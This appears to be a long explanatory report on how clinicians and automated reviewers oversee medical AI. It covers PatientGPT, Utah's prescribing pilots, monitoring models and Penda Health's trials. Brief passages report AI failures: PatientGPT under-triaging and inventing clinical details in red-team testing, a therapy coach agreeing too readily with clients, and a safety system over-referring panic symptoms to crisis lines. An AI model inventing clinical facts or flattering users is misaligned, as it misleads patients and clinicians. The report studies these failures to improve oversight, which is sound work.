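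Directing reviewers' attention to doubtful cases has the best experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so the gain may not come from the traffic light alone.

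Those physicians could still examine every case. Reviewing only the uncertain ones is a bigger step, and its safety depends on how many of the errors are among them. Suppose software flags 200 of the 1,000 drafts, and reviewers who concentrate on these catch 80% of the harmful ones they contain. If the flagged drafts include 14 of the 20 harmful ones, about nine still reach patients, nearly the same as before with a fifth of the work. If they include only six, about 15 do. The psychiatric triage test showed that a chatbot's own confidence would be a bad basis for the flags. Separate checks look more promising. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), written rules and a majority of AI judges together caught 97% of planted faults. But if such checks passed a dangerous draft, they could make a physician less vigilant, much as the missing prompts did for the NHS readers.

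### Reading the drafts afterwards

A reviewer reading last month's messages can take half an hour on one, look up the patient's record and ask a colleague. The extra time should help, because time pressure enlarged the pathologists' errors, but knowing that a physician approved the message may anchor the reviewer's judgment. Retrospective review also can't help the eight patients who have already received harmful drafts unless someone reaches them within the intervention window.

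Researchers can estimate how many errors the first reviewers missed by having a second group read the same drafts later. Suppose physicians reviewed 1,000 AI drafts and caught 12 harmful ones. A second group then reads the original drafts without seeing the edits and finds 15 harmful ones, including nine of the first group's 12. The first group therefore caught nine of those 15, or 60%. If that rate holds for all the harmful drafts, there were 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20, including two that neither group noticed.

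The estimate assumes that the groups miss errors independently. They probably don't, because a subtle omission is hard for everyone to spot. If both groups tend to overlook the same drafts, the true number of harmful ones is higher than 20 and the physicians' catch rate is lower than 60%. A draft like Marta's could easily be among those that both groups miss.

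## Deployments that moved from checking every case to checking a sample

Most services cannot have a clinician read every case for long. As use grows, they tend to have clinicians read a sample and add an automated reviewer to check the rest. Hartford HealthCare, a health system in Connecticut, made this change within weeks in 2026, and Utah has written similar stages into its agreements with companies whose AI prescribes drugs.

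### PatientGPT at Hartford HealthCare

Hartford developed its chatbot, PatientGPT, with K Health, a clinical AI company that Hartford partly owns. Patients use the chatbot inside Hartford's portal. After they log in, it can read their medical history, medications and past visits to Hartford, so they don't have to upload anything. Padmanabhan Premkumar, president of Hartford's medical group, calls this access crucial (Cheney, 2026, *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?*).

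*Hospitals roll out chatbots* (Palmer, 2026), a STAT News article, describes two modes of PatientGPT. It answers general medical questions from a large knowledge base and sometimes adds details from the patient's record. For example, someone who asks about gut pain while taking Mounjaro, a weight-loss drug, gets an answer that mentions the prescription. When patients ask about their own symptoms, which happened about a third of the time in early testing, PatientGPT switches to an intake mode. Its questions also draw on fixed clinical flowcharts, and its tone becomes more brusque. It ends by recommending a telehealth visit, a primary care appointment, urgent care or an emergency room. If the patient needs urgent or emergency care, it stops answering questions.

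A flowchart can require certain questions, such as whether a vomiting patient with type 1 diabetes has missed any insulin. That question could have changed Marta's advice. But the flowchart helps only if the software recognises that the patient is describing symptoms, and it could easily classify a question about gut pain on Mounjaro either way.

Before launch, testers tried to make PatientGPT fail, a practice called red-teaming. PatientGPT failed in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, according to a preprint that Palmer summarises. It under-triaged urgent symptoms, directed patients to the wrong care and invented clinical details. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess, told Palmer that such a rate is not abnormal and that a very low one would suggest the testers had not tried hard enough. The preprint did not specify the scenarios, so the figure is hard to interpret. Laurah Turner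 of the University of Cincinnati expects real patients to be "messier, less predictable" and less likely to seek more urgent care on their own.

In March, Hartford ran a pilot in which a provider monitored each of about 400 real conversations. K Health's founder, Ran Shaul, said the pilot revealed no apparent safety issues and "we think we passed the test". If none of the 400 conversations had a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate. If only a third of them concerned the patient's own symptoms, the upper bound for those conversations is just over 2%.

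The pilot's clean result is also compatible with the red-team result. If 1 real conversation in 100 resembled the high-risk scenarios, and PatientGPT failed in 8.5% of those, about 1 conversation in 1,200 would go wrong. A pilot of 400 conversations would then have a 71% chance of containing no failures.

Hartford began offering PatientGPT to tens of thousands of established patients in April. Providers now review about 20 randomly chosen conversations a day, and a separate AI agent continuously reviews every conversation. Hartford also plans to study each batch of about 1,000 new conversations and to report to its AI governance board for every 500 to 1,000. In May, the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* still described the programme as a pilot with nearly 400 conversations.

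Other health systems have since adopted the chatbot. *Novant Health Partners with K Health* (Pennic, 2026) reports a launch in the Carolinas, and *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) reports one at Atlantic Health. These systems' patients and clinics differ from Hartford's, so Hartford's 400 conversations are weaker evidence there.

Turner asked what happens "when something goes wrong in one of the unreviewed conversations". She asked how Hartford would detect harm to a patient if PatientGPT under-triaged them and the AI reviewer did not flag the case, and whether patients could report problems themselves. Premkumar replied that patients already face risks in health care, and that it is better for them to connect to a health system they trust "rather than a random chatbot".

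He may well be right about that comparison. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, also considers a hospital's chatbot "structurally safer" than one with no route to an appointment. But the reply doesn't cover how Hartford would find the patient Turner described. Hartford could search its own records for everyone who came to one of its emergency departments within three days of PatientGPT recommending slower care. This would miss people who went to other hospitals or stayed at home, but it wouldn't require anyone to have read the conversation.

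### What 20 random reviews a day can find

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Reviewers who read 20 a day will find one harmful conversation every 50 days on average. In 30 days they will read 600 and have about a 45% chance (1 − 0.999^600) of finding at least one. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 3,000, which would take 150 days.

These figures barely change as a service gets busier, but the number of patients harmed rises. Reviewers take 50 days, on average, to find one harmed patient. In that time, about 50 patients would come to harm in a service with 1,000 conversations a day, and about 500 in a service with 10,000. The chance that a reviewer reads a given patient's conversation is 2% in the smaller service and 0.2% in the larger one.

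Reviewers find more harm with the same 20 reviews if they choose the conversations by risk. The table compares a sample of all conversations with a sample from only the third in which patients ask about their own symptoms, on the assumption that all the harm occurs in that third.

| | 20 from all conversations | 20 from symptom conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
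| Average time to find one | 50 days | 17 days |
| Chance of finding any in 30 days | 45% | 84% |
| The same, if reviewers recognise only 60% | 30% | 66% |

Random samples are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 5% of answers gave the wrong instructions for fasting before a blood test, a daily sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including one on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. Hartford's daily sample could therefore help improve PatientGPT's ordinary answers quickly, while a fault that affects one patient in a thousand could go unnoticed for months.

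### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has a legal programme that temporarily waives some rules so that companies can test AI under state supervision. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI under this programme to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Patients verify their identity and photograph a pill bottle or label, and the software checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

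The state did not require access to the patient's usual medical record for the pilot, though the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered doing so. Without that record, the software may depend on the patient to mention a poor kidney test result that makes a diabetes drug unsafe.

Nolla Health's pilot began in October 2026 and covers new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla lasts 12 months from launch and states that the waiver is not an endorsement of the technology.

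| | PatientGPT | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician approves each case first | No | First 250 patients | First 100 |
| Clinician checks each case, without approving it first | Pilot of about 400 | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th |
| Clinician checks a sample | About 20 a day | 5–10% a month | Weekly |
| Upper bound if no failures before sampling starts | 0.75% | 0.24% | 0.6% |

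The middle stage could still protect patients, because a physician who reads a renewal the same afternoon and disagrees with it can often phone the pharmacy before the patient collects the drug. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes this review as happening "soon after" Doctronic's AI issues the prescription, but the agreement calls it retrospective and sets no deadline. A week's delay would matter little for most acne creams but could matter a great deal for the two blood thinners on Doctronic's list.

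Pharmacists provide another check, even after Doctronic's physicians have moved to reviewing only a sample of renewals. They can see that a renewal came from an AI and may refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the renewal pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

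The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. This extra review could raise the rate but never lower it. Nobody rechecked the other 91% of cases for renewals that the first physician should have stopped. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

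When the AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and thought it was too cautious in the other 31%. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would probably help patients who need their medicine, but the 91% figure would then apply to an earlier, more cautious version of the software.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to analyse the cases in which its AI and physicians disagreed, and the reported cases were "minor-to-moderate" at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but does not require it to contact every patient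 afterwards, so the reports may miss patients who have a bad reaction and see another doctor.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason at the time, but it will no longer apply once the AI can issue renewals by itself. In August the pilot was still in its first stage.

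The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that stage. If the report is right, physicians would have reviewed decisions for about 350 patients before the final stage instead of 1,250. If they found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.86% instead of 0.24%.

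### Automated reviewers

Hartford and Doctronic both use a second AI to review every interaction. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a system. It covers 352,649 conversations between therapy clients and an AI coach over ten months. The coach is run by Grow Therapy, a US company. Three of the five authors work for the company and another advises it.

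Grow Therapy uses one automated reviewer during the conversation and another afterwards. Each time a client sends a message, one language model writes the coach's reply while a second checks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, violence at home or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about the client's safety and suggests help. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. This can protect the client in time, but the second model could miss a harmful reply to an ordinary message because it checks what the client writes.

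A separate model later scores every conversation for qualities such as safety, empathy and clinical appropriateness. Clinicians use the scores to decide what to read. They prioritize safety events, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of unflagged ones.

Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. This shows that the flags are useful, but it doesn't give the share of poor conversations that the model catches, which also depends on how many it flags. If the model flags a share f of all conversations, the share of poor ones it catches is

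4f / (1 + 3f).

The model catches only about 17% of the poor conversations if it flags 5% of all conversations, and half if it flags 20%. Scult and colleagues do not report f. "Low quality" covers much more than harm, so the model may be better or worse at finding dangerous conversations.

Clinicians found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so the company adjusted the system's thresholds. They also found that the coach agreed too readily with clients' accounts of other people, partly because it could draw on a long history of the client's own descriptions. The company shortened that history. Scult and colleagues report that both changes worked, but give no figures.

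They also argue that reading everything can reduce safety, because people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about 30 minutes. Experiments on reviewers give this concern some support. But Grow Therapy did not compare its approach with full review, so its experience can't show which would have caught more errors.

Fang and colleagues provide better evidence on what an automated reviewer misses, because they knew the correct answer for every case. They tested a commercial program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Their monitor uses five other models that they trained for the same task. Each model classifies the scan as showing bleeding or not, and the monitor counts how many agree with the commercial program. The monitor doesn't need a radiologist's answer, so it can warn the radiologist while they are reading the scan.

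| Five monitoring models | Program right | Program wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed with the program | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

A radiologist who checked only the scans with some disagreement would read 1,302 of the 2,919 and find 454 of the program's 592 errors, or 77%. All five models also made the other 138 errors. Most of the scans with these errors showed extremely subtle bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding. Adding more models of the same kind may not help much with such scans, since whatever misled the first five could easily mislead a sixth.

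The benefit also depends on how common bleeding is. Fang and colleagues looked at scans that the program had classified as clear but the monitor had marked as doubtful. When 30% of patients had a bleed, correcting the errors in these scans improved accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms in 1.1% of cases. When 5% had a bleed, the improvement was 0.41% and the false alarm rate was 1.4%.

A chatbot and its automated reviewer may share even more errors if both are language models trained on similar text. They may also lack the same facts. Marta's transcript did not mention missed insulin, so an AI reviewer would lack that information, as the chatbot did. Clinicians therefore still need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations and to use sources other than the transcripts to check what happened to patients.

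Even an imperfect automated reviewer can find far more harmful conversations than a small random sample would. Suppose a chatbot holds 1,000 conversations a day, one of which is harmful, and the reviewer flags 80% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. Clinicians would read about 51 flagged conversations a day and find about four harmful ones every five days, compared with one every 50 days if they read 20 random conversations a day. But only about 1 in 60 flagged conversations would be harmful, which could make clinicians less attentive. The patient also benefits only if someone reads the flag in time, which for Marta meant the same night.

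### Where case-by-case authorisation ends

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. The scale applies to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. The illustrative examples in the table do not come from the paper.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
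| A0 | Gives information | Explains what ketoacidosis is |
| A1 | Gives advice | Suggests how soon to seek care |
| A2 | Prepares an action that a person must authorise | Drafts a renewal for a physician to approve |
| A3 | Acts within set limits without authorisation for each case | Sends a renewal straight to the pharmacy |
| A4 | Manages care and adapts it over time | Keeps adjusting a patient's insulin dose |

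Case-by-case authorisation ends between A2 and A3. In Utah's renewal pilot, this happens when the AI first sends a renewal to a pharmacy without a physician's approval, which under the agreement would be for the 251st patient. Physicians will still read every decision at that point, but they will no longer be able to stop a bad renewal before the AI issues it. The later move to a 5–10% sample does not change the level, but it makes physicians much less likely to notice an error.

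The scale is less helpful for chatbots that only give advice. Marta's chatbot would probably be at A1, below a system that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign, even though no clinician could catch its mistake before it reached her. Liu and Liu recommend recording both a system's level and how strongly it influences decisions. For systems that patients use at home, that influence may be a better guide than the level to how much review the system needs.

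Liu and Liu also suggest a written safety case for each level of authority, setting out the evidence from that deployment and the remaining risks. If the conditions the case relies on no longer hold, they propose that the operator withhold the action, lower the level or suspend the system. They stress that more autonomy is optional, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Their paper is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that following it makes care safer.

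### What should loosen or restore review

The Doctronic agreement moves from one stage to the next after a set number of patients. It lists measures for each stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists refer a renewal to a physician, but it sets no pass marks. The last stage adds patient satisfaction and the time taken to issue a renewal. The state has said Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before leaving the first stage, without defining the term. A company and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether 91% agreement is good enough.

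It would be better to set the length of the full-review stage by the rate of harm the service is prepared to accept. If that rate is 1 in 1,000, the service would need about 3,000 cases without a failure under the rule of three, far more than the 250 patients in Doctronic's first stage or the 100 prescriptions in Nolla's. For acne creams, a higher rate of mild reactions may be acceptable, so a few hundred cases may be enough. A service could also loosen review for one group of drugs at a time, starting with those for which a mistaken renewal does little harm.

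Near misses, such as drafts that a physician corrects before release, can provide evidence sooner than harms because they are more common. Physicians' agreement with the AI is weak evidence unless the service has also measured, perhaps by planting errors, how often physicians miss mistakes. Ideally, the people judging the results would have no financial interest in them, but this is difficult when the reviewers work for the company or the hospital owns part of the developer.

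Services also need to decide in advance when to restore full review, because people may be tempted to explain away a bad month. Suppose a service samples 100 renewals a month, accepts that 1% will be inappropriate, and returns to full review if it finds three or more inappropriate renewals in a month's sample. If the true rate stays at 1%, the service will return to full review unnecessarily in about 8% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, it has an 88% chance of returning to full review in the first month.

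That rule would be almost useless for rare, serious harm. If the rate of dangerous renewals rose from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, a sample of 100 would have only a 39% chance of containing even one. After a single confirmed case of such harm, the service should again require approval before release for the drug or symptom involved while someone investigates. The service would have to look for these cases in hospital records, patients' complaints and pharmacists' referrals as well as in its sample.

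A change to the software should also restore some of the earlier review. If Doctronic tunes its AI to approve more renewals, physicians could go back to approving the kinds of renewal that the old version would have refused, because the earlier results provide little evidence of how safely the AI handles them. The other renewals could stay at their current level of review.

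## Trials of guidance delivered inside routine care

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI software to check clinicians' work, whereas in most of the arrangements described so far a clinician checks an AI's advice to a patient. The software, AI Consult, reviews the notes while the patient is still in the clinic, so a correction can change that patient's treatment. Researchers have twice compared clinicians working with and without the software, first by rating their notes and then in a randomised trial that followed patients for two weeks.

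### How AI Consult works during a visit

Clinical officers handle most consultations at Penda. They study for three years and then work under supervision for a year. They treat everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior doctor to ask. In 2024 Penda gave them a language model they could consult by clicking a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer version, which runs without a click. When an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the record system sends everything typed so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The instructions sent with the notes summarise clinical guidelines and Penda's own practice, and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns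 a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

A green tick means the model flagged no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer may open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can then leave the plan unchanged.

Penda first considered running the check only when an officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. The officer could still change the plan at that point, but had often explained it to the patient already and found it awkward to take back. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to type during the consultation.

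NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which an alert came in time to change the patient's care. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

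AI Consult can use only what the officer has typed. If Marta had gone to a Penda clinic, the officer would probably have recorded her type 1 diabetes, but might not have asked about missed insulin. AI Consult might not have flagged the omission, because early versions raised so many red alerts about incomplete histories that Penda made the threshold more lenient.

### Errors in 39,849 visits

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits from this period. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the software. The main results cover visits from March onwards, after officers had a month to get used to the software. The error rates in the table are approximate because they were calculated from the published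 reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The reductions are useful, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult. When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed on whether there was an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement normally makes a real difference look smaller, and it is unlikely to have produced these reductions.

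In the first month, before Penda's managers began pressing officers to act on the alerts, history-taking errors were 17% lower with AI Consult and testing errors were 14% lower, but the smaller reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could have been due to chance. The software also ran silently for officers without access, so Korom and colleagues could compare how often the final check was still red in each group. The rate was initially 35% to 40% of visits in both groups. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each officer how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others. The March results therefore reflect the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

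Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those it reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of the patients had no outcome recorded. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial

Follow-up was much better in the trial that began on April 22, 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment. Research assistants who did not know which group the officer was in phoned each patient on days 3 and 14.

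The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the officer's group, decided which events counted as treatment failure.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
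| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |
| Lost to follow-up | 61 | 29 |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The estimated difference was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

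In the AI group, 61 patients were lost to follow-up, compared with 29 in the other group. These are few compared with the thousands analysed, but each group had only about 100 treatment failures. If 20% of the missing patients in both groups had a treatment failure, the failure rates would be 2.4% and 2.1%, and the conclusion would be the same. If all the missing patients in the AI group had a treatment failure and none in the other group did, the rates would be 3.4% and 2.0%. This second scenario is very unlikely, but it shows how much a few dozen missing patients can matter when an outcome is rare.

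### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The AI group had slightly more treatment failures. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted result favours AI Consult. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that NPR reported is the adjusted figure.

The likely explanation is that the two groups had different proportions of patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker or more likely to return, the group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures even if the software has no effect.

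| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

Patients do better with AI in each clinic but worse with AI overall, because two thirds of the AI patients attended the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The model that Agweyu and colleagues used mostly avoids the problem because it allows for differences between clinics. It also allows for differences between officers, which keeps one busy officer with many failures from dominating the result.

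The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on the model being right. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but the method behind them pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average, so they are not 14 independent confirmations.

### Better notes without better outcomes

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or adults with high blood pressure started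 treatment.

One possible reason is that AI Consult improved the notes directly. An officer may have asked about allergies but written down the answer only after an alert. The software also made it easy to copy its suggestions into the record. A physician who later reads the fuller note will probably rate it higher, even if the patient received the same care.

A real improvement in care may not show up within two weeks. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which the officer diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked a blood test that showed anaemia. After an alert, the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. This improved the patient's care, but their throat would probably have recovered just as quickly without it. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out that many primary care patients have illnesses that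 get better by themselves.

The best evidence on how ratings and care can diverge comes from two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined the same patients separately and provided all the treatment, so the AI did not affect their care. The physician later rated both versions of each worker's plan without being told which was which.

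The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said in 95% of cases that the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had met the patients found almost no improvement. Three academic physicians also rated plans for 59 patients, working only from the records. These patients were chosen mostly because the first physician had judged their plans harmful or very different from each other.

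| Who rated the plans | Patients | Had an error before AI feedback | Had an error after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians | 59 | 63% | 48% |
| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | 93% | 90% |
| On-site physicians, main sample | 450 | 64% | 63% |

The academic physicians were not necessarily wrong. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics gave more credit for treating it, perhaps because they knew more about the long-term risks. The on-site physicians may have thought that the high blood pressure had little to do with the patient's visit, or that the patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

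Laboratory tests provided a check independent of anyone's opinion. After the AI's feedback, the workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one test of each kind was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. The feedback did not significantly change how often patients with these conditions would have received the right treatment.

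The Nigerian result is a good reason not to treat higher ratings based on the notes as proof that patients received better care. It does not prove that AI Consult's better ratings failed to reflect better care, because the Nigerian workers had less training than Penda's officers and used a different tool, without a coaching campaign.

### What happened after 1,000 red alerts

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. It judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232 (23.2%). This is a fairly good response, because clinicians dismiss older kinds of alert far more often. Yet the panel judged the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%).

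That figure includes decisions by officers who followed some or all of the advice, so it is not the share of good alerts that officers ignored. Officers ignored only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed at least part of the advice. Even if every officer who followed it fully was also wrong, at least 289 of the unjustified decisions came from officers who followed only part of it. The main problem therefore seems to be that officers acted on only some of the advice. An officer might, for instance, order the missing test but keep an antibiotic that the patient did not need.

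Some of the 716 decisions may have been better than they looked. The panel worked from the records, and an officer who skipped a test because the patient could not afford it may not have written that down.

A review of red alerts also misses errors for which no alert appeared. In the 2025 study, the physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where AI Consult's last check of the treatment was green. Some of these apparent errors may reflect strict or inconsistent rating, but a green tick does not prove that the plan is sound, and it could encourage automation bias.

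Officers sometimes accept bad advice too. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when officers still had to click a button for advice. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), and in 67 of those it appeared at least partly in the final notes. In 118 cases the advice removed or reduced a risk in the officer's own notes. In 62% of visits the officer changed nothing. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice, but the margin between risks removed and risks added was uncomfortably small.

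In Nigeria, the health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out useful advice. About 53% of all the AI's suggestions would have brought their plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the suggestions they followed. Clinicians' freedom to reject advice is a weak safeguard if they need the advice because of gaps in their knowledge.

### How many patients a trial needs

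Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That would be a remarkable effect for software that only comments on notes. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would still be well worth having, since it would prevent one failure for every 200 patients. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

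The factor 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 80% power (the chance of detecting the effect if it is real) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.015, the part in square brackets is 0.0344 and the difference squared is 0.000025, so n is about 10,800. Because the difference is squared, an effect half as large needs roughly four times as many patients.

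The formula assumes that every patient provides independent information. But patients who see the same officer are all affected by that officer's habits, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients who each see a different officer. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the sample size by 1.5.

| Effect to detect | Patients per group | After allowing for shared officers |
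|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |
| Death or hospital admission from 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 82,000 |

The trial had about 4,700 patients per group, which was enough for the first row but far too few for the others. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda receives more than 1,000 visits a day, so enrolling that many would take months even if every visit qualified and every patient agreed. The team considered extending the trial but decided against it because of cost and practical difficulties.

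A trial could instead enrol patients at higher risk, perhaps those with diabetes who are vomiting. If 10% of them would normally have a treatment failure, detecting a fall to 7.5% takes about 2,000 patients per arm, before allowing for patients who share an officer. The result would apply to patients like Marta but provide little evidence about children with colds.

### AI that prepares patients for an appointment

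From November 2025 to May 2026, Google researchers ran a randomised study of AI chatbots for people preparing for a medical appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 866 conversations with 802 American adults. Some used a chatbot that asked about their situation, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the clinician and wrote a summary. The others used the same underlying language model with only minimal instructions.

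In a survey immediately after the conversation, 73.8% of those who used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the others. Clinicians who read a sample of completed conversations rated the structured chatbot's conversations as more comprehensive and found no significant difference in safety. The clinicians' ratings did not correlate with the patients' own ratings of how prepared they felt.

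The researchers asked about the appointment itself 14 days later. They received only 95 responses, and 59 of those people had seen a clinician.

| | Structured chatbot | Minimal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen a clinician | 46 | 13 |
| Visit matched what the chatbot had led them to expect | 78.3% | 69.2% |
| Raised the topics they had prepared | 71.7% | 69.2% |

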